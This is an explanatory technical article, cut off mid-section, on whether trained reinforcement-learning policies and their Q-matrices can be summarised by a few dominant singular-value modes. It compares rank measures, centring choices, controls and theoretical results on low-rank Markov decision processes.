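# Low-rank structure in neural policies: can a trained agent be summarised by a few dominant patterns?

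## What it means for a policy to have a few dominant patterns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a function that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. In most current work a neural network computes that function, and it has far too many weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to read. Some researchers hold that the function is much simpler than the network that computes it. They think a policy is close to a sum of a few large patterns, and that the rest is small enough to discard.

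### The agent and its policy

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field, sets out the standard vocabulary. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An action is something the agent can do, either a choice from a finite list (the buttons of a game controller) or a continuous quantity (the torque on a robot's joint). After each action the world changes and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Researchers usually discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

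A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. When there are finitely many actions, the network's last layer outputs one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. When actions are continuous, the network usually outputs the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the agent samples its action from that distribution.

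Many agents also learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which gives the expected discounted future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the Q-function is that of the best possible policy, picking the action with the highest value in each state recovers that policy.

### Writing a policy as a matrix

With finitely many states and actions a policy is already a table, one row per state and one column per action. Suppose a small vehicle meets an obstacle on its right or on its left, near or far, and can steer in four ways:

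| State | Hard left | Soft left | Soft right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle right, near | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Obstacle right, far | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Obstacle left, near | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Obstacle left, far | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses any matrix as a sum of simple matrices called modes. Each mode has a pattern over the states, a pattern over the actions, and a size, called its singular value. The mode's entry for a given state and action is the product of the state's value in the first pattern, the action's value in the second, and the singular value. Every pattern has length one, and the state patterns of different modes are at right angles to each other, as are the action patterns.

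A four-by-four table can need as many as four modes, but this one needs only two. The larger mode has a singular value of 1 and the pattern (½, ½, ½, ½) over both states and actions. It contributes 0.25 to every cell, which is the average action preference. The second mode has a singular value of 0.6 and the pattern (½, ½, −½, −½) over both states and actions. It adds 0.15 where the vehicle steers away from the obstacle and subtracts 0.15 where it steers towards it, so it encodes which of two situations holds. The remaining singular values are zero because the distance to the obstacle makes no difference to what the vehicle does.

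Truncation means keeping the largest modes and setting the others to zero. Keeping both modes here changes nothing, but keeping only the larger makes every entry 0.25, so the vehicle steers at random. If it earns 1 for steering away from the obstacle and 0 otherwise, its average reward falls from 0.8 per step to 0.5, even though the remaining mode accounts for about 74% of the table's total squared size. The same problem can arise in other tables of probabilities. Such a table has no negative entries, and its largest mode can always be written without them too, which makes that mode a kind of average. Differences in behaviour between states, which are most of what anyone wants to know about an agent, tend to be in the smaller modes.

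Real agents usually have more than four states. *Low-Rank Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Mazoure, Doan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first explicit framework for truncating policies. It builds a table by running the trained agent, sorting the resulting states and actions into bins that each hold an equal share of the visits, and evaluating the policy at the middle of each bin. The table therefore has its finest resolution where the agent spends the most time.

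Binning is impractical for Atari video games, where each state is a screen image. In *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead sampled 32 states at random and recorded the network's Q-values for the 18 possible actions. They reasoned that if the full matrix has few modes, a sample of its rows will too. This is correct, but finding few modes in the sample is weaker evidence that the full matrix has few, since 32 random screens can easily miss the rare ones in which the agent does something unusual. The number of modes also can't exceed the number of columns, however intricate the game. Finding only four modes would therefore be informative in a game with 18 actions, but not in one with four actions, where four is the maximum.

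With continuous actions, the layout of the matrix becomes a choice. If the only action is one torque, a table of Gaussian means with a row per state has a single column, so its rank is one whatever the agent has learned. *Matrix Low-Rank Approximation For Policy Gradient Methods* (Rozada and Marques, 2024) avoids this by splitting the coordinates of the state into two groups. For a pendulum, the rows could be angles, the columns angular speeds, and each entry the mean torque. A torque that is a weighted sum of angle and speed then gives a matrix of rank two. This is a valid notion of low rank, but it describes how the parts of the state combine and has little to do with how many patterns of action the agent has.

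Rozada, Wai and Marques (2025), in *Multilinear Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Policy-Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the scheme to tables with more than two indices. For discrete actions, they imposed low rank on the logits, not on the probabilities. This choice matters a good deal because a policy's rank depends on which numbers go into the table and how they are laid out.

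### Why truncation keeps the largest modes

The justification comes from Eckart and Young (1936), *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*. They had in mind tables of test scores, with individuals along one side and tests along the other. They asked which matrix of a given lower rank is closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences over all entries.

They argue, roughly, that at the best approximation no small rotation of its patterns can reduce the error further. The approximation must therefore use the same patterns as the original matrix, which leaves only the singular values to choose. Because the patterns are at right angles, the squared error from dropping some modes is the sum of their squared singular values, so dropping the modes with the smallest singular values adds the least error. In the steering example, the error of the one-mode table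 is 0.6, and no other table of rank one comes closer. The best approximation is unique unless the last singular value kept equals the first one dropped.

The theorem weights every entry equally, so a state that the agent meets once in a million steps counts as much as one it meets constantly (unless the bins already correct for this, as those of Mazoure and colleagues do). It also guarantees nothing about reward. Truncating a table of probabilities can produce negative numbers or rows that do not sum to one. Mazoure and colleagues suggest passing each row through a softmax to fix this, but a softmax changes the probabilities even when no mode has been dropped. Applied to the untruncated steering table, it would reduce 0.4 to about 0.29.

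### A claim that can fail

The low-rank claim about a trained agent can be tested by writing the policy's outputs as a table and keeping only k modes, with k far below the largest possible number. For the claim to hold, the truncated table must stay close to the original in the states the agent actually meets, and an agent that acts on the truncated table must earn nearly the same reward.

How closely a few patterns reproduce a policy's actions does not determine how much of its return they preserve. A small error can ruin a robot's return if it occurs in the one state where the robot stands at the top of a staircase, while a large error does not reduce the return in states where every action is equally good.

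Some policies can't be summarised by a few dominant patterns. One example has 100 states and 100 actions, both numbered from 1 to 100. The reward for action a in state s is −(s − a)², and the next state is random whatever the agent does. The best policy picks the action with the same number as the state. Its table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all 100 of its singular values equal 1. Keeping ten modes preserves only a tenth of the squared size. Many truncations are equally good, and one of them gets ten states right and sets the other 90 rows to zero. Yet the rule "pick the action with the same number as the state" describes the policy completely. A policy that isn't low-rank may therefore still have a short description, but not as a sum of a few terms that each pair a pattern over states with a pattern over actions.

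The claim matters for interpretability, the effort to work out what a trained network computes in terms that people can check. If the claim held for some agent, an analyst could explain the agent's choices, up to a known error, by examining each mode in turn to see which states weigh heavily in it and which actions it favours. This would be much easier than interpreting the network's weights directly.

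Deciding whether the modes are meaningful enough to name is harder. Eckart and Young asked whether the components of a table of test scores could stand for real, independent abilities. They wrote that this reading would be supported if two separate groups of people took the same tests and both tables gave the same patterns over the tests, within reasonable error. The natural counterpart for a policy is to compute the action patterns from two separate sets of states. A pattern that appears in only one set probably reflects the sample more than the agent.

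### Five objects that share one word

Papers on "low-rank" reinforcement learning study at least five different things.

| Object | What its matrix contains |
|---|---|
| Policy outputs | Action probabilities, logits or mean actions, by state |
| Q-matrix | Expected discounted future reward, by state and action |
| Features | Activations of the network's last hidden layer, by state |
| Weight updates | For each layer, its weights after reinforcement learning minus its weights before |
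| Behaviour | Measurements of what the agent does over time in its environment |

A policy's Q-function, features, logits and action probabilities can differ in rank, so low rank in one does not by itself imply low rank in another. In the matching task with 100 states, for example, the best policy earns a reward of zero at every step, so its Q-function is −(s − a)² = −s² + 2sa − a², a matrix of rank three. A network can represent the policy with a single feature, the number s, and logits equal to β(2sa − a²), where β is a large constant that sharpens the choice. The features then have rank one and the logits rank two, but as β grows the probabilities approach the diagonal table, which has 100 equal modes.

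Conversely, the Q-matrix can have full rank while the greedy policy, which always takes the best action, has rank one. This can happen when one action is best in every state but the values of the other actions vary irregularly from state to state.

Mazoure and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal policy can be far more complex than a relatively simple value function. They also argue that when a policy is a softmax of the Q-function, the two are nearly the same object. But the two can differ in their number of modes, as the matching task shows. *Tensor and Matrix Low-Rank Value-Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the Q-matrices of several simple problems are close to a sum of a few rank-one matrices, but it adds that the actions inferred from them are usually of more interest. A low-rank Q-matrix does not establish whether those actions also follow a few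 dominant patterns.

If the last layer is linear, the table of logits or Q-values is the feature table multiplied by a weight matrix, plus a constant for each action, so its rank can exceed the rank of the features by at most one. The features, however, can have a much higher rank than the table. In a game with 18 actions, the Q-matrix has at most 18 modes, even if the network has hundreds of features and uses them all.

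Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, study the features. In their design, an encoder turns the state into D numbers, a fixed projection reduces these to k, and the parts of the network that compute the policy and the value receive only those k. Those parts may be nonlinear, and then even the inequality above need not hold. They also distinguish their question from research on low-dimensional spaces of policies, which studies how few numbers are needed to tell apart the policies in a family. A few numbers can be enough to identify each policy in a family even if every one of those policies is a high-rank table.

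Weight updates are even further removed from actions, since every change to an early layer passes through the nonlinear layers above it before it affects an action. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) applies the SVD to parameter updates, though its example is modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) rather than reinforcement learning. The dominant directions of those updates matched no localised structure in the weights or activations, but they did correspond to coherent changes in the network's input-output function.

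Behaviour depends on the environment as well as the policy, so two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches behave identically. Identical actions can also come from very different internals. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) demonstrates this with a control experiment on agents whose networks carry a memory from step to step. It compares behaviour with internal activity using canonical correlation, a method that finds matching directions in two sets of measurements. In the trained agents, the correlation stayed above 0.7 in all ten dimensions examined. In a randomised network constrained to output exactly the same sequences of actions, it fell sharply after the first three dimensions.

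## How low-rank structure is measured

Suppose an agent has two states, two actions and this Q-matrix:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 101 | 99 |
| State 2 | 99 | 101 |

In an example with two states and two actions, the agent should take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. The better action in each state has a value of 101, and the worse one has a value of 99. The SVD of this value matrix gives two modes. The first has a singular value of 200 and puts 100 in every cell. The second has a singular value of 2 and adds 1 to the better action and subtracts 1 from the worse one. By every common measure except exact rank, the matrix has one mode or barely more. But truncating it to one mode leaves 100 in every cell, so the agent can no longer tell which action is better.

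Large shared offsets like this arise easily. If an agent receives an extra reward of 1 at every step of a task that never ends, and γ is 0.99, every Q-value rises by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. This changes nearly every measure of rank without changing any of the agent's decisions.

### The measures

The singular values are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. The exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which is 2 here. It is not very informative for a trained network, because rounding and small irregularities in the outputs make almost every singular value at least slightly positive. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) examined 679 real networks, from brain wiring to food webs, and also found that the exact rank was often comparable to the number of nodes, even where a few singular values dominated.

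The approximate rank is the smallest k for which the first k singular values reach a set share of the total, usually 99%. Two versions are in use. Sang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware Low-Rank Q-Matrix Estimation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the singular values themselves:

σ₁ + … + σₖ ≥ 0.99 × (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Yang and colleagues add up the squares of the singular values. Both groups call the result a share of the "variance", although that word fits only the squares. In the two-by-two example, the larger mode's share without squaring is 200/202, or 99.01%, so the approximate rank is 1 at a 99% threshold but 2 at 99.5%. With squaring, the share is 99.99%, and the approximate rank is 1 at either threshold.

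Since any threshold is arbitrary, some researchers add measures that need none. The stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

In the example, the stable rank equals 40,004/40,000, or 1.0001. It is low whenever the largest singular value dominates, no matter how many small ones there are. Its inverse is the share of the matrix's squared size that the largest mode holds. The measure is called stable because, as Thibeault and colleagues point out, small perturbations of the matrix hardly change it.

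Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, defined the effective rank of a matrix as exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is an entropy. Each pᵢ is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change its effective rank. In one of their examples, the entries of a four-by-four matrix depend on a correlation ρ. Its exact rank stays at 4 until the correlation is perfect, but its effective rank is only about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9.

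The effective rank of the Q-matrix above is 1.06. This is further from 1 than the stable rank because small shares contribute disproportionately to entropy. The smaller mode holds 1% of the total but contributes about 80% of H.

The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is usually a squared singular value. It equals 1.0002 in the example. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" lower bound on rank: with n equal values it gives n, and if one of them shrinks a little, it gives something between n − 1 and n.

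The same name can refer to different measures. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), a paper on the structure of conscious experience, uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) keeps the entropy formula but applies it to eigenvalues, which for a covariance matrix correspond to the squared singular values of the data matrix. It also proves that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy measure when both are computed from the same eigenvalues.

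Rozada and colleagues use the normalised Frobenius error, which depends on the chosen approximation as well as the matrix. It is the Frobenius norm of the error divided by that of the original matrix, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, keeping one mode gives an error of 2/√40,004, or about 1%. A threshold of 99% on the sum of squared singular values still allows an error of up to √0.01, or 10%.

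Rozada and colleagues also need a notion of rank for tensors, which are tables with more than two indices. The PARAFAC rank is the smallest K for which every entry is a sum of K products, each with one factor per index:

X(i, j, l) = Σₖ aₖ(i) · bₖ(j) · cₖ(l)

The PARAFAC rank of a table with two indices is its exact rank, so it is 2 in the example. With more indices, it also depends on how simply the coordinates of the state combine. Suppose an agent on a 100-by-100 grid of positions and speeds pushes only where the position index equals the speed index. Its table of states by actions can have rank 1, because there is one pattern over states and one over actions, but its PARAFAC rank is 100. Merging the state coordinates into one index can lower the rank, as it does here, but never raises it.

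The Eckart–Young theorem, which gives a matrix's best low-rank approximation from its singular values, has no general counterpart for tensors. The analyst therefore has to fit a tensor approximation separately for each rank K by numerical search and plot the error against K.

### Where the measures disagree

The two-by-two matrix has too few singular values for the measures to differ much. Two other matrices, used here for comparison, have 18 singular values each, as an 18-action game might give. In the "halving" spectrum, each singular value after the first is half the one before. In the "flat tail" spectrum, the largest is 10 and the other seventeen are 1.

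| Measure | Two-by-two | Halving | Flat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Approximate rank, 99% of plain sum | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| Approximate rank, 99% of squared sum | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Stable rank | 1.0001 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Participation ratio | 1.0002 | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Effective rank | 1.06 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| Error after keeping one mode | 1% | 50% | 38% |

Of the two larger spectra, the flat tail has the lower stable rank, but its effective rank is almost three times the other's. Stable rank gives the better picture if the seventeen small modes are noise, and effective rank does if they are rare but deliberate responses. Applying the entropy formula to the squares would cut the flat tail's effective rank from 11.5 to 2.3, so naming the measure without giving its formula tells the reader almost nothing.

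Whether the participation ratio or the effective rank is the more cautious measure depends on what the researcher hopes to show. *BenchScope* (2026), a method for estimating how many independent abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures, favours the participation ratio because it tends to be low, which reduces the risk of overstating the number of abilities. A researcher who claims that a policy is simple risks understating its rank, so the effective rank is the safer choice.

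### Removing the offset

No measure in the table warns that the two-by-two truncation destroys the policy. Subtracting each row's mean does. Both rows of the Q-matrix average 100, and what remains is

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | −1 |
| State 2 | −1 | 1 |

This matrix has a single mode, of size 2, which determines the whole decision. All the measures of rank equal 1, about the same as before, but keeping only one mode now preserves the decision instead of losing it completely.

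Subtracting the same number from every entry in a row changes neither the best action in that state nor the softmax probabilities. It removes only the information about how good the state is on average, which matters for understanding the value function but not for choosing an action.

It matters which mean is subtracted. Statisticians more often subtract the average over samples, which here is each column's average over states. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which studies how varied the outputs of language models are, centres its numerical representations of texts because the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum. For a Q-matrix, subtracting the column mean is wrong if the question is about decisions. If action 1 were better by 2 in both states, subtracting column means would leave a table of zeros, as if the agent had no preference.

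It is sensible to report rank both with and without subtracting the mean. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) reports a threshold-based rank, an entropy-based rank and the stable rank for simulated networks, then repeats the calculation after subtracting each node's mean.

### Few actions, few states

A low number can also result from the game having few actions, since the table's rank cannot exceed the number of actions. Row-centring makes each row sum to zero, which lowers this limit by one, to 17 in an 18-action game. Some Atari games, including Pong, have six actions or fewer. In a game with two actions, the limit after centring is one, so the single mode in the example above was inevitable and is not evidence that the agent is simple.

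Thibeault and colleagues suggest dividing the effective rank by the dimension of the matrix, so that 3 out of 18 and 3 out of 4 look as different as they are. That works when the task fixes the number of actions. With continuous actions the analyst decides how many to sample, and the ceiling is whatever the analyst chose. Sang and colleagues use 64 states by 64 actions. They offer a more useful yardstick, which is the number of dimensions in the action itself. If the Q-value rises linearly with the torque on each joint, at a slope that depends on the state, the rank is about the number of joints, however many actions go into the table. (An additional term that depends only on the state can add one.)

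A small batch of states can miss the unusual ones. Suppose 990 of 1,000 states follow one pattern of values over actions, and each of the other ten has its own pattern. The full table can have rank 11, but a random batch of 32 states contains none of the unusual ones about 72% of the time, so most batches have rank 1. Yang and colleagues drew 10,000 batches from each Atari game and plotted the whole distribution of ranks, which can reveal rare high-rank batches that an average would mostly hide.

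Small samples also bias some measures downwards, even when no state is unusual. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* distinguishes the true participation ratio, defined over all possible inputs, from the one computed on a sample. If the values of 18 actions varied independently and equally across states, the true ratio would be 18, but a batch of 32 states would give about 11.

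### Which states, and how finely divided

Rozada and colleagues analysed trained pendulum policies by evaluating them on a uniform grid covering every combination of state coordinates. The agent may never reach many of the states on such a grid. Training gave no reward feedback on the network's output in those states, so a smooth, low-rank pattern there may reflect how neural networks extrapolate more than what the agent learned.

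Mazoure, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, instead draw their bins from the states the agent visits, which gives rare states very little weight. If all rows have similar size, a state that the agent meets once in 10,000 steps accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the sum of squares, so even a 99.9% threshold can discard it. Both choices affect the result, so a careful study would try both.

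Continuous quantities also need a grid spacing. Yang and colleagues solved the problem of balancing an inverted pendulum on three grids and computed the approximate rank of the resulting Q-matrices:

| States × actions | Approximate rank | Rank as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 400 × 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 2,500 × 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 × 4,000 | 8 | 0.2% |

The rank doubled while its share of the ceiling fell by a factor of twenty. Any smooth function behaves this way, because once the grid is fine enough, each extra row is nearly a copy of its neighbours. The shrinking share is therefore no evidence of simplicity, but the fact that the rank levelled off at 7 or 8 is better evidence. The coarse grid probably understated the rank because it left out fine adjustments. The best controller on that grid let the pendulum stray by 1.49 degrees on average, compared with 0.18 degrees on the finest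 grid.

### Logits or probabilities

If the agent in the two-by-two example chooses through a softmax with the Q-values as logits, it takes the better action with probability 0.88 and the worse one with probability 0.12. The table of these probabilities has singular values of 1 and 0.76, so its stable rank is 1.58 and its effective rank is 1.98. The table of logits has a stable rank of 1.0001 and an effective rank of 1.06, even though both tables describe the same agent making the same choices.

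As in the matching task with 100 states, sharpening the choice raises only the rank of the probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 5 brings both measures of that rank very close to 2. An agent that grows more confident during training can therefore show a rising rank in its probabilities even if the pattern of its preferences stays the same.

The rank of logits is also ambiguous, because adding the same constant to every logit in a row leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Two networks can therefore produce identical probabilities from logits of different rank. Centring each row by subtracting its mean removes the ambiguity, and there seems to be no good reason to measure the rank of logits without doing this.

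### Patterns fixed in advance

The SVD computes its patterns from the table. Mazoure and colleagues also tried patterns chosen beforehand, using the Fourier basis (waves of different frequencies) and wavelets (short local ripples). Each pattern's coefficient is its inner product with the policy, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Truncation keeps the patterns with the largest coefficients.

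For a given number of modes, a Fourier approximation can't have lower error than the SVD. Each Fourier mode is a wave over states multiplied by a wave over actions, which gives a table of rank one, and by Eckart and Young's theorem no sum of k such tables is closer to the original table than the sum of its k largest SVD modes. But each SVD mode of a 2,500-by-1,000 table takes 3,501 numbers to store, whereas a Fourier mode takes one coefficient and a label identifying its wave. Mazoure and colleagues compare the methods by number of parameters, and by that measure fixed patterns such as Fourier modes are competitive with the SVD.

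An analyst can compare Fourier coefficients from two agents directly because they refer to the same waves, whereas SVD patterns differ from agent to agent. When two singular values are nearly equal, a slight change in the data can also replace their patterns with mixtures of the two, so it is risky to give either pattern a name.

### Comparison with a control

A rank of 3 is hard to interpret without knowing the rank of a table with no learned structure. One control is to shuffle the values within each state's row, independently of the other rows. This preserves how good each state is and how much its actions differ in value, but breaks the link between states and particular actions.

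Every shuffle of the two-by-two Q-matrix also has an approximate rank of 1, so that finding is not evidence of structure. The same problem occurs in larger tables. A 32-by-18 table whose entries are each 100 plus independent random noise of standard deviation 1 has an approximate rank of 1 by the formula of Yang and colleagues. The offset contributes 5.76 million to the sum of squares and the noise about 576, so one mode reaches 99.99% of the total. Summing the singular values without squaring them would give a rank of roughly ten. After row-centring, the squared version gives about 16 out of a possible 17, which is correct for noise.

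An untrained network is a different control, since its outputs may already be smooth and low-rank. Sang and colleagues come close to this comparison by tracking the rank of Q-matrices through training, and they found that it fell. They drew the states and actions from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that changes as the agent learns, so the fall may come partly from the data. Evaluating the untrained network on the trained agent's states would separate the effect of training from the effect of the changing data.

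Random matrix theory provides a control that needs no second network. Kritchman and Nadler (2008) test the singular components one at a time to see whether noise alone could have produced one so large. Thibeault and colleagues give the simplest case. In a large square matrix of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/N, where N is the number of rows, the singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. A real pattern of size σ added to this matrix stands out only if σ exceeds 1, and it then appears as a singular value of σ + 1/σ. For example, a pattern of size 1.5 appears at about 2.17, but one of size 0.9 can't be distinguished from the noise. The errors of a trained Q-network are hardly independent from cell to cell, so these numbers are at best a rough guide.

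A mode can also pass a noise test without affecting what the agent does. In the two-by-two example, the mode that determines the agent's action is a hundred times smaller than the one that has no effect on it.

### Truncating the policy and running it

All the measures so far average over the table, so they can hide an error in the one entry that changes an action. Sam, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Overcoming the Long Horizon Barrier for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, note that most theoretical guarantees for recovering a low-rank matrix bound its Frobenius error, whereas most analyses of reinforcement learning need a bound on every entry. In a 32-by-18 table with entries near 100, for example, a Frobenius error of 1% allows a single entry to be wrong by about 24.

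If an agent always takes the highest-valued action, its choice in a state stays the same as long as every entry is off by less than half the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. In the two-by-two matrix, the gap is 2 and truncation shifts every entry by exactly 1, so the two actions tie.

The strongest test is to run the truncated policy in the environment and compare its average return with the original's for each number of modes. An agent using the one-mode version of the raw two-by-two matrix does no better than chance, while one using the single mode of the row-centred matrix matches the original's return. Running the agent also reveals compounding errors, as when a slightly wrong action leads to a state where the truncated table is even less accurate.

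The comparison needs two baselines. The first is the policy after binning but before truncation. Mazoure and colleagues attribute the possible loss of return to sorting states and actions into bins, pruning states that the agent rarely visits, and dropping modes, so a truncated policy may do badly because of the binning. The second baseline is a random agent. If it gets 90% of the full policy's return, a one-mode policy that gets 95% has recovered only half of the trained agent's improvement over random.

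Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on four control problems. They hid part of each finished Q-matrix, filled the gaps with an algorithm that favours low rank, and found that the resulting policies performed almost exactly like the optimal ones. The algorithm penalises the sum of the singular values but doesn't fix how many are kept, so the experiment supports low-rank structure but doesn't measure how many modes the policy needs.

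A truncated policy can earn as much reward as the original and still behave differently. It can reach the same reward by a different route, or earn the same on average with different risks. When Mazoure and colleagues kept half of the coefficients of a policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak engine must get a car up a hill, the standard deviation of the returns fell from 28.1 to 11.0. The smaller spread may be welcome, but it means the truncated agent does not behave like the original.

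Return also does not measure how a policy behaves in states that the agent does not reach during the test. The pruned policies of Mazoure and colleagues act at random in every state that the original never visited, and this barely lowers their return as long as the environment stays the same. Testing whether a few modes also reproduce what the agent would do after a shove or on unfamiliar ground requires starting the original and reduced policies in those situations and comparing their actions directly.

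## What theory predicts about the rank of values and policies

Under strong assumptions about the environment, there are theoretical results in which the structure of a task determines the rank of a good agent's Q-matrix. The results for policies are mostly counterexamples to such a link, so it is still useful to measure the rank of a trained agent's values and actions.

The results concern Markov decision processes, which model environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action. A table P(s′|s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, and r(s, a) gives the expected reward. Researchers call P "low-rank" in two senses, only one of which makes the Q-matrix low-rank.

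### Low-rank Markov decision processes

In a low-rank Markov decision process, each transition probability is an inner product of two lists of d numbers, where one list depends on the current state and action and the other on the next state:

P(s′|s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′)

Theorists call the numbers in φ "features", but these describe the environment, not the activations of an agent's network. *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (Modi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that have to discover φ. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the agent knows φ and that the reward is linear in the same features, so that r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ for some fixed list θ.

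Under both conditions every policy has a Q-function that is linear in the d features. Let V(s′) be the expected discounted future reward from state s′ under the policy. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

= ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ + γ Σ ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ V(s′)

= ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, where w = θ + γ Σ μ(s′)V(s′)

with each sum running over all next states. Changing the policy changes only w. (Jin and colleagues prove this for tasks of fixed length without discounting, but the steps are the same.) If the reward isn't linear in φ, the result still holds with r added as one more feature.

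Jin and colleagues also prove a partial converse for environments where every state has at least two actions with different features. If one step of policy evaluation always turns a function linear in φ into another function linear in φ, whatever the policy, then the transition probabilities must be linear in φ too. So assuming linear transitions is close to the weakest assumption on the environment that guarantees policy evaluation preserves linearity.

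None of this limits the rank of the Q-matrix, because each φₖ is a table of states by actions and can have any rank. Take an environment with 100 states and 100 actions, where the agent earns 1 if its action has the same number as the state and 0 otherwise. After a match, the environment draws the next state at random from states 1 to 50, and after a miss from states 51 to 100. Two features are enough to describe this environment, φ = (1, 0) for a match and φ = (0, 1) for a miss. If γ is 0.9, an agent that always matches gets a discounted return of 10, so the optimal Q-value is 10 for a match and 9 for a miss. That matrix has rank 100. One singular value is 901, mostly from the offset of 9 shared by all entries, and the other 99 equal 1. Subtracting each row's mean leaves 99 equal nonzero singular values, so no mode is dominant.

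The number of features also has to be small for the assumption to mean much. As Jin and colleagues point out, any environment with finitely many states and actions satisfies it if φ has a separate entry for every state–action pair.

### Low rank along the actions or the states

Sam and colleagues warn against confusing low-rank Markov decision processes with the structure that they study. P is a table with three indices. A low-rank Markov decision process separates the next state from the current state and action, which stay together in φ. Sam and colleagues instead separate the action from the other two:

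P(s′|s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s′, s) gᵢ(a) and r(s, a) = Σᵢ hᵢ(s) gᵢ(a)

where i runs from 1 to d. Substituting these into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ [hᵢ(s) + γ Σ uᵢ(s′, s) V(s′)] gᵢ(a)

The term in square brackets depends on the state and the policy but not on the action, so Q is a sum of d terms, each the product of a pattern over states and a pattern over actions. Its rank is therefore at most d for every policy. The same argument works if the state is the index that factors out. Either condition bounds one of the three numbers in the Tucker rank, which counts the independent patterns along each index separately.

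If the gᵢ(a) are nonnegative and add up to 1, each action can be seen as a mixture of d basic actions, because taking action a has the same effect as picking basic action i with probability gᵢ(a). For the rank to be at most d, the reward must use the same gᵢ as the transitions. If the reward has its own action patterns, the bound rises to the total number of patterns in the two sets.

In an example from Sam and colleagues, an agent pushes a brick along a frictionless surface towards a target point. The brick has 40 possible positions and 20 possible velocities, which makes 800 states, and the agent can choose from 1,000 pushes between −0.5 and 0.5. The simulation rounds the new velocity down to the nearest tenth, so the pushes fall into only about ten groups with different effects. The reward doesn't depend on the push, so every policy's Q-matrix has a rank of at most about ten. This low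 rank, which comes largely from the rounding, agrees with the rank that Sam and colleagues computed for the optimal policy's Q-matrix.

The example does meet the condition along the actions, but their own argument for it is different and seems to be mistaken. They note that at most 20 states can lead to any given next state, and conclude that 20 patterns over states are enough. But that count applies to each next state separately, and the condition needs one set of patterns that works for all of them. States that lead to different positions have no next state in common, so at least 40 patterns over states are necessary.

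Sam and colleagues expect approximate low rank to be common in physical tasks. They argue that if rewards and dynamics vary smoothly, a fine grid of states and actions gives tables whose approximate rank grows at most logarithmically with the grid's size. This is plausible for noisy systems. In a deterministic system, however, the probability of reaching a particular next state jumps from 0 to 1 as the action changes, so the transition table isn't smooth even if the motion is. The Q-matrix is then only as smooth as the value function V, which can be very rough.

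Small errors in the factorisation can matter too. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the factorised transition probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of 1% for each state and action. Because V can be as large as 100, this error can shift a Q-value by up to about 1. That equals the largest possible reward for one step and may well exceed the gap between two actions.

### When only the optimal Q-matrix is low-rank

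The condition above applies to every policy. A weaker assumption requires only the optimal policy to have a low-rank Q-matrix, so the Q-matrices of all other policies can have full rank. Agents in training are not optimal, and neither are most trained agents, so researchers can infer little from this assumption about the matrices they would compute.

It also gives a poor basis for filling in missing values. Sam and colleagues construct two tasks with two states and two actions, in which the optimal Q-matrix has rank one at every step after the first until rewards are paid out at the end. The learner can't sample one of the four cells and has to infer it from the others:

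Q(2, 2) = Q(1, 2) × Q(2, 1) / Q(1, 1)

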